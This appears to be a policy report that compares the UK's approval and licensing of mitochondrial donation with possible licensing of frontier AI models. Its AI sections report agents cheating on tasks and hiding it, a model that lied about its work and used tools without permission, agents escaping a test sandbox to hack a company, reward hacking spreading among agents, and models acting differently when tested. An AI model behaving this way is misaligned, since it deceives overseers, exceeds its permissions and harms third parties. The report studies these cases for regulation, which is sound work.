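Much of the panel's comparison was with embryo testing. It collected figures for 11 children born after their parents had used testing to avoid mitochondrial disease. In most cases the level of mutant DNA at birth was close to the level in the tested embryo, but doctors had transferred some embryos with high levels. One child, born after the transfer of two embryos with 53 and 59 per cent mutant DNA, had 63 per cent at birth. Another child came from an embryo with 12 per cent and had 52 per cent in urine cells six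 weeks after birth. Clinics were therefore already offering a treatment in which mutant DNA started at higher levels than in mitochondrial donation and sometimes changed unpredictably. That made the risk of mitochondrial donation look less exceptional, although it did not show how large the risk was.

The panel responded to reversion by recommending limits on who could have the treatment. In 2013 and 2014 it had thought mitochondrial donation might eventually suit every patient with a mitochondrial DNA disorder and might even be preferable to embryo testing. In 2016 it recommended the treatment only for women for whom embryo testing would be inappropriate or unlikely to succeed, usually because all or nearly all of the mitochondrial DNA in their eggs was mutant. The 2015 Regulations allow a larger group to have the treatment, because they do not require a woman to show that embryo testing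 would fail.

The restriction did not make reversion less likely in any one pregnancy, and reversion could be more harmful in the chosen group. If all of a woman's mitochondrial DNA is mutant, reversion can only bring back mutant DNA. If she has a mixture of mutant and normal DNA, the DNA that takes over may be normal, as it was in the only line from a patient's egg that reverted in Oregon.

The restriction instead meant that the women treated had less to lose if reversion occurred. If such a woman conceived naturally, her child would inherit almost entirely mutant mitochondrial DNA, so even complete reversion would leave the child with roughly the level it would have had anyway. A woman with some good embryos, however, might give up a fairly well understood treatment for one with an unknown risk. The restriction also meant that fewer children would be exposed while doctors learned more.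 The panel said that clinics could extend the treatment to other women if the first results were good, including "the absence of any significant reversion". Because the limit was not in the regulations, the HFEA could relax it without returning to Parliament.

### Whether the panel lowered the bar

David Clancy, a biologist at Lancaster University, complained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to fourth scientific review* that the panel had never clearly defined "safe" and seemed determined to keep to its "direction of travel". He asked what proportion of children with inherited disease the panel would accept, how severe the disease could be, and what result would have made it advise against treatment.

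The panel had no published answer to those questions. It listed critical experiments but mostly did not specify which results would count as failure. The exception was the monkey study, which had to produce normal offspring, and the panel dropped it. When the stem-cell work produced reversion, there was no agreed rate above which treatment should wait. The panel had to decide what the result meant after seeing it, when experts who have followed a field for years are most likely to interpret it in line with their existing view.

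Clancy's own estimates are less convincing. He took the Oregon result to mean that reversion could happen one time in six, or perhaps one in 18 if doctors screened for the relevant differences in DNA, and suggested that one in 30 pregnancies might produce a child with mitochondrial disease. He did not explain the last figure, and all three rest on cell lines. He also quoted a passage about the panel's "direction of travel" as evidence of its attitude, but the passage comes from the 2014 review, which predates the reversion results. The panel, however, published no estimate of its own.

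He objected most strongly to the comparison with natural conception, because using a donor's egg would also avoid the disease. David King of the campaign group Human Genetics Alert had made the same argument after the 2011 review. He also warned that handling embryos in this way could disturb the chemical marks that control genes. In later reviews, the panel found no evidence of a significant effect, though it could not exclude one. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society was another long-standing opponent.

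Morrow's worry about mismatched DNA also gained some new support in 2016. When researchers exchanged mitochondria between two distantly related types of mouse, they got only one live pup from 359 embryos in one direction, though embryos developed normally in the other. The panel replied that the two types differed at 391 points in their mitochondrial DNA, while two people most commonly differ at about 45, and repeated its point about inbred animals. In another study, mice with mitochondria from a different strain lived 16 per cent longer than usual. The panel still advised clinics to consider matching donors, but added that an unmatched donor might sometimes be better.

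The record shows that the panel both loosened and tightened its requirements. It dropped one critical experiment but added another that turned out to be a harder test for the treatment, and by then two groups had carried out the human experiments it wanted in 2011. It also became stricter about who should be treated. Clancy's criticism was reasonable on reversion, however. The panel had asked for the stem-cell studies to find out whether carried-over DNA would multiply. They found that it sometimes did, and treatment went ahead without an explanation of why.

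The panel's main defence, which it had used since 2013, well before the reversion results, was that laboratory and animal experiments could never give complete reassurance and some risk would remain until doctors tried the treatment in people. Bert Smeets, a geneticist at Maastricht University who supported the 2016 decision, agreed that "there is an end to what can be done pre-clinically". No further work on cell lines could have settled whether reversion happens in a child. But the same was true in 2011, when the panel still wanted three more experiments, so the argument cannot establish when laboratory work is sufficient. It does make following the children part of the safety evidence, and the panel strongly recommended that clinics do this for the long term, although parents could decline.

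## Setting comparable thresholds for AI models

The expert panel had a list of experiments to wait for and a measurement, carryover below 2 per cent, that researchers could link to a child's risk of disease through a mathematical model. AI developers have plenty of tests that could go on such a list. They can count how often a model cheats or gives in to an attacker, but they have no accepted way to convert that count into an expected number of people harmed.

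### Capability thresholds

The closest equivalent in AI to a critical experiment is the test for a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold back a model. The leading developers write their own thresholds. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework that sets them, and OpenAI has two that overlap. OpenAI (2026) calls the older one, the Preparedness Framework, the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to meet Californian and European law.

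The newer framework covers severe risks, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. OpenAI sets three tiers of ability for cyber attacks, for chemical and biological weapons, and for loss of control over a model. It has no settled tiers for harmful manipulation, which it thinks companies may handle better by monitoring models after release.

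A model reaches the top cyber tier if, with tools attached, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that tier if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target from start to finish. OpenAI's examples include running a campaign without direction and adapting when the target's defences improve.

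To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI starts with automated tests that approximate the dangerous ability. It sets in advance the score that would suggest the model has reached the next tier. A low score can help rule out the ability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, so OpenAI also considers attacks by human experts, outside advice and more expensive tests by third parties before making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It has treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out.

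OpenAI applied this rule to GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that the model met the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold, which it describes in much the same terms as the top cyber tier. Astra could still go on sale, but with stronger safeguards, and Axios reported that only a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber capabilities.

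OpenAI's rule is stricter than the test the panel used in its first three reviews, which a little-studied treatment could pass. A model that few people have studied fails OpenAI's rule because nobody can rule out the danger. A regulator should copy this part of the framework.

However, the rule depends on OpenAI to apply it. The tiers don't specify the test scores that would trigger them, and a "holistic judgment" gives the company a lot of discretion. OpenAI can also change the thresholds. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, after Astra neared the critical level. The panel also changed its list of experiments, but it had no product whose release depended on the result.

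### Testing how a model tends to behave

Capability tests measure what a model can do when testers push it, but testers also need to know what it tends to do on ordinary tasks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

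A broader comparison appeared in December. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security startup Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

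The table gives results for eight of the 20 models. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
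| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. The two Gemini 4 models differ by more than a factor of two, even though they come from the same company and generation. So a regulator could not approve a developer once and assume that its next model would behave like the last.

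With a limit of 5 per cent, the four OpenAI and Anthropic models in the table would pass and the other four would fail. With a limit of 1 per cent, only GPT-6.2 Astra would pass. No research on cheating agents is comparable to the modelling behind the panel's 2 per cent figure, so a regulator would have to choose the limit largely by judgement.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would still average 0.8 per cent. If that one scenario involved, say, a hospital's records, the average would be the wrong figure to regulate.

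### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because of how the model behaved in tests. It was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

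Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the company scrapped the release because the model had become worse than its predecessor in two areas (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

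The case shows that a company can stop a product close to launch for failing its own standard, although Zeff called such decisions rare. It is weaker evidence about the published capability thresholds, because OpenAI objected to the model's behaviour, not its level of ability. The company describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. In the reported remarks, Jain compared the model with the previous one but gave no figure for how much deception would be too much. No regulator ordered the decision, and an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI would make it again.

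Holding back the model does not seem to have delayed OpenAI for long. Seven weeks later, Gray Swan listed results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models. That test does not measure everything that went wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, but the result suggests a developer can sometimes improve a model's behaviour within weeks.

OpenAI also introduced an alignment test for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, which checks how closely a model does what people want. Because the test can block even internal use, it can catch problems before the company's own staff start to rely on the model.

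### What 1,000 clean tests can prove

Suppose a regulator did set a maximum failure rate, and a model then completed 1,000 tests without failing. If the true chance of failure in each test is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that the results leave open at 95 per cent confidence, the testers set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent.

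If the true failure rate were above 0.3 per cent, the model would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. The rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 tests cannot show that. At 0.3 per cent, 10 million uses would produce about 30,000 failures.

Halving the limit takes twice as many tests. To show with the same confidence that a model would fail no more than once in 10 million uses on average, testers would need about 30 million tests without a failure. A single failure in the original 1,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.47 per cent.

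Whether 30,000 failures are acceptable depends on the harm each one causes. A company might tolerate that many badly formatted spreadsheets, but one complete set of instructions for a biological weapon could be too many. A regulator would need different limits for different harms, and for the worst harms, no practical number of tests would be enough to show that a model meets the limit. The regulator would also have to rely on other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the necessary knowledge or that nobody outside a small group can use it.

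Low failure rates are even less reassuring when people are trying to cause the failure. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, people tried to break through the safeguards of 24 models. They succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts on the hardest model to break, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4 per cent on the easiest. GPT-6.1 Terra is not the model OpenAI shelved. By the same arithmetic, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts at a rate of 0.3 per cent would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may need fewer attempts.

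### Why the tests must resemble real use

The 0.3 per cent limit applies to real use only if the tests are a fair sample of it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how misleading an unrepresentative sample could be. In its 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models, many of the agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat.

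Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34 per cent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer turned down a teammate's attempt. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had previously seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

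A regulator that tested such agents one at a time could record a low failure rate and approve a product that companies then used in teams. More tests of single agents would make the estimate more precise, but they still wouldn't measure how often teams fail. The panel had a similar difficulty with its evidence from stem cells. AI testers are better placed because they can build a team of agents and give it realistic work before release, though they still have to guess how customers will use the model.

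### How testing a model differs from testing a cell

Some AI models can recognise a test and behave differently from the way they would in ordinary use. The panel did not face this problem with its stem cells, which do not respond to being tested. A good result from an AI model may mean that the model is safe, or only that it behaves well when it detects a test. Realistic tests reduce this problem, but testers can't be sure they have removed it.

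Testing can also cause harm outside the laboratory. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. An approval process that requires tests of dangerous capabilities must therefore also set security rules for those tests.

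Cheating also inflates scores. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited the results of 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and found that more than a third of passes involved cheating. A regulator that looked only at the scores would have overestimated the models' ability to do these dangerous tasks legitimately and missed their tendency to cheat, which is itself dangerous.

AI tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Once models score close to 100 per cent, a test cannot show which is more capable or how far their abilities exceed what it measures. Nor can it help rule out a dangerous ability, which requires a low score. The experiments on carryover did not get easier to pass over time, as AI tests do,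 so the panel could use much the same list for five years. A list of AI tests might need replacements several times a year.

Even a good test result applies only to the version tested. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, added the Sol and Luna models later that month and was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October. The cancelled model was more capable than its predecessor but less honest. A regulator that had approved GPT-6 Astra would have needed to assess the update separately, even if OpenAI presented it as an improvement.

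Tools can change a model's abilities even if the model itself stays the same. A chatbot that can only describe an attack becomes more dangerous if someone connects it to software that can carry out the attack. OpenAI accounts for this by treating the result of a one-time capability test as a minimum, since users may later find better tools or better ways to draw out the model's abilities. A regulator could test each model with the strongest tools available and add a safety margin, but it could not test tools that don't exist yet.

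### Safety cases

Because no single test is enough, some researchers want developers to make a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that the risks of using a system in a particular setting are acceptable. The idea comes from other industries, and the 2024 paper *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* gives aviation and nuclear power as examples.

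A developer might, for instance, want to supply hospital security teams with a model that has strong cyber abilities. It would claim that the model is safe enough for this use, and might argue that only vetted staff can log in and that filters stop them from attacking systems outside the hospital. It would need evidence for each argument, such as the results of attempts to break in or get past the filters. A reviewer could then look for the weakest argument. If the developer later offered the model to the public, the argument about vetted staff would no longer apply and the case would fail.

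The panel's 2016 verdict resembled a safety case in that it judged the treatment safe enough only for selected patients. But the panel wrote its own reasoning, whereas an AI developer writes the safety case for its own product. That safety case could become a sales document unless a sceptical reviewer has the power to refuse it.

OpenAI wants to use this kind of document before a model is finished. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

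When OpenAI accepts a model's risks under its governance framework, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. Licences could now include a list of such conditions, so that the regulator and the developer agree beforehand on what would reopen the decision.

### Publishing the tests in advance

An AI regulator could adapt the panel's published list of critical experiments. It could require a developer to test a model's dangerous abilities when the model has access to tools, let outsiders attack the model's safeguards, and run teams of agents on long tasks. If the regulator published its list, developers would know what to prepare for, and the public could see whether the regulator dropped a test after a bad result.

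Publishing the questions would ruin many of the tests, because developers could train their models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. A regulator could publish the type of test, the number of runs and the threshold for failure, while keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly. The American government keeps even the threshold secret, which the risk of training on the answers does not justify.

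Stating what counts as failure would improve on the British process, which mostly left this undefined. OpenAI already sets some of its test thresholds in advance. A regulator could require every developer to submit its thresholds before testing begins, and forbid changes to them while a model is under review.

Choosing the scores is harder. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before going beyond each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company did not specify the exact threshold or how a developer would pass the check. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Different laboratories can measure perplexity, as they can carryover. But perplexity reflects general ability more than danger, and a model that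 predicts text well is not necessarily dishonest or easy to misuse.

### Comparing a model with the best alternative

The panel compared mitochondrial donation with the other ways these women could have a genetically related child, and did not require zero risk. AI developers already make similar comparisons, but with different baselines. OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, while Anthropic, in the Fable dispute, compared its model with others already on the market. OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the company's middle tier if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what unlimited access to those tools would provide.

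Whether a model is approved can depend on the baseline it is compared with. If a regulator allows each new model to be up to 10 per cent riskier than the latest one on sale, the permitted risk could reach about 2.6 times the original level after ten releases, although no single decision would have looked reckless. A fixed baseline, such as the level of risk in 2021, prevents this drift but becomes less useful over time. If an open-weight model already offers the same dangerous help, refusing to approve a closed model denies people its benefits and may prevent little harm. A regulator could use the fixed baseline to decide which safeguards a model needs, and current alternatives to decide whether refusing release would protect anyone.

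Doctors can identify the alternatives for a particular patient and estimate whether embryo testing would work for her. A general chatbot has no single alternative, because it may replace a search engine for one user and a programmer for another. The comparison works better if the licence is for a specific use. A security team trying to find flaws in its network before attackers do may have no good substitute for the strongest model, while most customers would lose little without the model's cyber abilities. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it limited those abilities in GPT-6 Astra to trusted testers.

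If developers choose the alternative their model is compared with, they have an incentive to pick one that makes the model look good. Critics of the panel made a similar complaint when it left donor eggs out of its comparison. For an AI model, the omitted alternative might be an older, safer version that does the job nearly as well, or a seven-week delay while the developer fixes the problem. The regulator should choose the comparison itself and publish it before the developer submits any results.

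## Licensing the clinic, its staff and each patient

After the expert panel reported in November 2016, the HFEA still had to accept its advice, license a clinic, assess the embryologists who would do the work and approve each patient before treatment could begin. An AI regulator would have to choose where to put similar checks. It could license the company that develops a model, the model itself, a particular use of it or the customers allowed to use it.

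### The decision of December 2016

The HFEA's board met in public on 15 December 2016 to decide whether clinics could start applying. The agenda allowed 95 minutes for the subject (HFEA, 2016, *Authority meeting*). Andy Greenfield, a board member, presented the report of the panel he had chaired and then took part in the decision. Ten members attended, six of them lay people, and all ten agreed to accept the panel's advice. The two absent members had also sent their agreement (Barton, 2017, *Minutes of Authority meeting 15 December 2016*).

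Greenfield told the board that the panel had not specified how the HFEA should respond if a treatment went wrong. The HFEA would use its judgement, so it started without a rule for when to suspend treatment. With only a few patients a year, it could expect to have time to consider each bad result. A popular AI model could harm many people before a board next met, so its licence should list the events that would lead to suspension.

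Members also doubted whether Britain had enough clinical geneticists with the expertise in mitochondrial disease to advise the HFEA's committees. Staff replied that they had already identified several, and that the committees could consult experts abroad if a British one had a conflict of interest.

The rules for applicants were ready by then. *Regulating mitochondrial donation* (2015), by HFEA policy manager Anton, had set them out 15 months earlier, after the HFEA consulted clinics, disease specialists and patient groups. On the day of the board's decision, Newcastle said it would apply within 24 hours, according to *“Three-parent babies” in UK from 2018?* (Law & Religion UK, 2017). An AI regulator could also publish its forms and evidence requirements before any developer has a model to submit.

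### What the clinic had to show

A British fertility clinic needs an HFEA licence for its ordinary work. To offer mitochondrial donation, it must apply to vary that licence. HFEA inspectors study the application and make an extra visit to the clinic. The HFEA's Licence Committee then decides whether to approve the change. The clinic goes through this stage once, unless it later wants to change its list of embryologists.

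The clinic's Person Responsible, who answers to the HFEA for how the clinic runs, submits the application. As Anton set out, this person must show that the clinic has validated its equipment and processes, and that everyone who carries out the technique or deals with the patients has the right training. The clinic also needs a plan for monitoring the children, including its links with mitochondrial disease specialists and how often it will contact families. The HFEA can require this plan but not complete results, because it has no legal power to make parents take part.

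### Targets for the embryologists

The HFEA also decided to assess each embryologist who would carry out the transfer. This went beyond the 2015 Regulations and the HFEA's usual checks on staff. Anton explained that an embryologist's skill affects how much of the mother's mitochondrial DNA ends up in the embryo, and so whether the child is free of the disease.

The HFEA had another reason to look closely at the staff. In draft guidance, it told clinics not to take cells for testing from an embryo that had been through the procedure, and Greenfield told the board that doing so might damage the embryo further. A clinic that followed the guidance could not measure carryover in the embryo it was about to place in a woman, so the embryologist's results on practice embryos had to be used instead.

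The board agreed three targets in December 2016, subject to more work on the wording:

- More than 70 per cent of the embryologist's embryos must survive the procedure.
- By the fifth day, the embryos must become blastocysts at least half as often as comparison embryos do.
- Carryover must average no more than 2 per cent, and must not exceed 10 per cent in any embryo.

The survival target would have ruled out Newcastle's older method, which 59 per cent of embryos survived, but the team had since reached 92 per cent, well above the target. The panel described the targets as minimum requirements that the HFEA should review as the techniques improved.

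The carryover target is the weakest of the three. An embryologist with nine embryos at 1 per cent and one at 10 per cent would average 1.9 per cent and pass. But the modelling the panel relied on found a significant chance of disease if an embryo started with more than 5 per cent mutant DNA. The HFEA's limit for a single embryo allows twice that level if all of the woman's mitochondrial DNA is mutant. Carryover in Newcastle's published embryos had never exceeded 5 per cent, so the HFEA could have set a stricter limit.

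The recommended targets also had no minimum number of embryos. An embryologist with a true survival rate of 60 per cent who practised on ten embryos would have about a 17 per cent chance of at least eight surviving, which was enough to pass. Requiring more embryos would make a lucky pass less likely, but donated eggs were scarce. Embryologists could save eggs by practising the handling on a single egg, removing its nuclear DNA and putting it back, but they still needed eggs from two women to measure carryover.

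Clinics could choose their own assessment methods but, according to the HFEA, they had to justify the choice, explain why they had left out other established methods and submit the raw figures. An AI regulator should ask for the same, because a developer that reports only a summary score can leave out the tests that went badly.

### The licence conditions

The HFEA added six conditions to the 123 that already applied to clinics. The table lists them as Anton proposed them to the board in September 2015.

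| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| T124 | A clinic may carry out either technique, or use the resulting eggs or embryos in treatment, only if its licence expressly allows it. It may not share the procedure with another clinic under a third-party, satellite or transport agreement. |
| T125 | The procedure must take place on the premises of a clinic licensed for it. |
| T126 | The clinic must screen donors for harmful mitochondrial mutations, assess the risk of conditions known in the maternal line, and explain that risk to the patient. |
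| T127 | Nobody may alter the DNA of an egg or embryo after the procedure, or add cells to the embryo. |
| T128 | The clinic may treat a named patient only after the HFEA has found that she meets the two legal tests of risk. |
| T129 | Only embryologists whom the HFEA has assessed and named on the licence may carry out any part of the procedure. |

Anton wrote that the HFEA had not sought conditions that merely restated the Regulations, although T127 and T128 nearly do. The repetition has some use, because if a clinic breaks a condition, the HFEA can act against its licence without waiting for a prosecution.

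T129 ties the permission to particular people. A clinic cannot get approval based on the record of a skilled embryologist and then give the work to a trainee. However, if its only named embryologist leaves, the clinic must stop the work until the HFEA has approved another.

### Newcastle's licence

Newcastle was the only clinic that had applied by 23 February 2017, according to the HFEA's *Mitochondrial donation licences* (2017). On 15 March, three months after the board's decision, the HFEA (2017) announced that it had approved the application. It stressed that this was only the first stage and that it had not yet approved any patient.

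The licence allowed pronuclear transfer, which the clinic would provide through the National Health Service, according to Newcastle University's *Newcastle awarded world's first mitochondrial licence* (2017). The team hoped to treat up to 25 women a year if it could find enough egg donors. In 2023 BioNews reported that Newcastle still held the only licence. With one clinic, the HFEA could supervise the work closely, but nobody could tell how much the results depended on the skill of Newcastle's staff and how much on the technique.

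### The tests for each patient

Newcastle then had to apply separately for each woman it wanted to treat. The HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee decides these applications by following a flow chart in the HFEA's *PGT-M* (2025). Before considering the patient, members confirm that the clinic has a licence for the technique it has specified and that only a named embryologist will carry it out.

The law requires a "particular risk" that a patient's eggs or embryos will have abnormalities caused by mitochondrial DNA. This test excludes almost nobody who would apply, because a mutation alone is enough to pass. Anton explained that if a woman carries a mutation in her mitochondrial DNA, even at a very low level, there is almost a 100 per cent risk that her eggs will have abnormalities.

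The committee must also find that anyone with those abnormalities would face a "significant risk" of serious mitochondrial disease. This takes more judgement. The clinic sends the woman's medical and family history, her level of mutant DNA, the level at which her mutation tends to cause illness, and the relevant research. To decide whether the disease is serious, members consider the most severe symptoms that could be expected in her case. A woman with mild symptoms can therefore qualify if her child might be much more ill.

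Since the board's decision in 2016, the committee has also had to consider whether embryo testing would be inappropriate for the patient or unlikely to succeed. The clinic must make a formal case that one of these is true, and an independent expert reviews the application. This question and the "significant risk" test mainly determine which patients are approved.

If the answer to any question is no, the committee can refuse the application or adjourn it and ask for more information. Approval covers only eggs from the named woman, and the committee must record its reasons.

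### One application from start to finish

Parallel Parliament's *IVF* (2021), a government answer to a question in the Lords, shows that the HFEA received the first application, M0001, on 28 June 2017 and that the committee approved it 64 days later, on 31 August. The woman had a mutation in MT-TK, a mitochondrial gene. The HFEA withheld the exact mutation to protect her identity.

BioNews' *Women selected for mitochondrial donation in UK* reported that the first two women approved both carried a mutation for MERRF syndrome, which causes twitching, weakness and progressive stiffness in the muscles. Carrying the mutation satisfied the "particular risk" test. The condition counted as serious because of the muscle disease, but the committee also needed evidence about each woman's mutation level and family to judge how likely a child was to develop it. The Newcastle clinic also had to explain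 why embryo testing was a poor option for each woman. Once the committee had accepted the case on each point and approved a woman, the clinic could use her eggs for pronuclear transfer.

Later approvals show that the "significant risk" test is broad. Of the first 26 women, at least seven had one of two mutations known to cause Leber hereditary optic neuropathy, a disease that causes loss of central vision, often in young adults. Many people with these mutations never lose their sight. The committee therefore doesn't limit the treatment to diseases that kill children or to cases in which the child would almost certainly fall ill. However, some of these women may have had a family history that pointed to a higher risk.

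### Thirty-five approvals and no known refusals

The committee had approved 35 patients by 1 July 2025, according to the HFEA, and 25 of them had undergone pronuclear transfer. The table combines the total of 35 with the dates in the 2021 answer and the figure of 32 in the HFEA's *Mitochondrial donation treatment*.

| Period | New approvals | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | 2 |
| 2018 | 10 | 12 |
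| 2019 | 5 | 17 |
| 2020 | 5 | 22 |
| 2021, to 1 December | 4 | 26 |
| December 2021 to 10 May 2023 | 6 | 32 |
| 11 May 2023 to 1 July 2025 | 3 | 35 |

The committee approved an average of about 4.5 patients a year, far fewer than the 25 that Newcastle had hoped to treat. Approvals also slowed. One of the last three appears in the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 12 March 2025* (2025).

The HFEA's published totals do not include any refusals. The reference numbers in the 2021 answer run from M0001 to M0027, but M0023 is missing. The committee may have refused that application, the clinic may have withdrawn it, or it may still have been waiting for a decision.

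The lack of refusals could mean that the committee approves whatever Newcastle sends, or that Newcastle knows the tests and applies only for women who will pass. The committee does refuse some other requests. According to the HFEA, in September and October 2016 it refused one of two applications for special directions, which clinics need for some imports and exports of eggs, sperm and embryos, and adjourned one of five applications for embryo testing. The need for approval probably affects which patients the clinic puts forward, but we can't tell by how much from the approval figures.

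### The value and cost of deciding case by case

Individual approval kept the number of people exposed to an uncertain treatment small and gave the HFEA regular chances to change course. If a child had become ill because of reversion, the committee could have considered this before deciding whether to approve the next woman. A general permission would have let the clinic continue until the regulator intervened. The clinic also had to send the HFEA annual reports on follow-up, so the committee did not have to rely only on published results, which did not appear until 2025.

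This caution made patients wait. The dates in the 2021 answer give a median of about 104 days between application and approval for the first 26 women. Waits ranged from 52 to 413 days, and seven women waited more than seven months. The answer does not explain the long waits, some of which may have come from requests for more evidence. A long delay matters to a woman in her late thirties because her chance of having a child with her own eggs is falling.

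The same committee uses a lighter system for most embryo testing. It approves a condition once, and any suitably licensed clinic can then test for it without seeking approval for each patient. The list of approved conditions has more than 2,000 entries, according to the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026). Applications for embryo testing rose from 45 to 84 in the year to March 2026, but each new approval could serve any number of families.

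However, a list of approved conditions has to be kept up to date. Frances Flinter, who sat on the 2016 panel and now chairs the committee, told the board in May 2026 that expert reviewers were checking whether the conditions still met the legal threshold, because medical treatment had improved. At the same meeting, the board agreed to remove a broad entry for "chromosomal rearrangements (various)". The board had also decided to let a staff panel handle straightforward applications for special directions, giving the committee more time for difficult cases.

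The 2015 Regulations require the HFEA to decide about a named woman, so it could not move mitochondrial donation to a list of approved diseases on its own authority. Even if the treatment became routine, ministers and Parliament would have to change the Regulations. An AI law that required individual approval should let the regulator relax the requirement once there was good evidence, and restore it if problems appeared.

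### Licensing the AI developer

The closest AI equivalent to a clinic's licence is a licence for the developer. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* in 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large developers as organisations instead of regulating single models or uses. For instance, a company might come under the rules because of how much it spends on AI research.

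This approach deals with some risks that reviewing a finished model would miss. An inspector could check how a company protects its models from theft, who may use them internally and whether staff can report a problem without losing their jobs. The licence would apply before the company had anything to release and would remain valid when the company updated a model.

But a good developer can still produce a bad model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor, and Google's two Gemini 4 models cheated at very different rates in Gray Swan's tests. The HFEA dealt with a similar problem by requiring clinics to have both a general licence and express permission for mitochondrial donation. Similarly, a developer could hold a licence that covers ordinary models and apply separately for any model that crosses a capability threshold.

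Suspending such a licence would be hard if it covered everything the company did, because hospitals, businesses and hundreds of millions of other users might lose a service over a fault in one new model. A regulator that could only suspend the whole licence would probably not act, so it would need the power to suspend one model, or one function of it.

Naming individual engineers on the licence would achieve little. An embryologist's technique directly affects carryover, whereas hundreds of people may contribute to an AI model, and none of them controls how it behaves. The Person Responsible is a more useful precedent. One senior person could sign the application, vouch for the evidence and be required to report problems. The regulator could also require the company to report when that person leaves.

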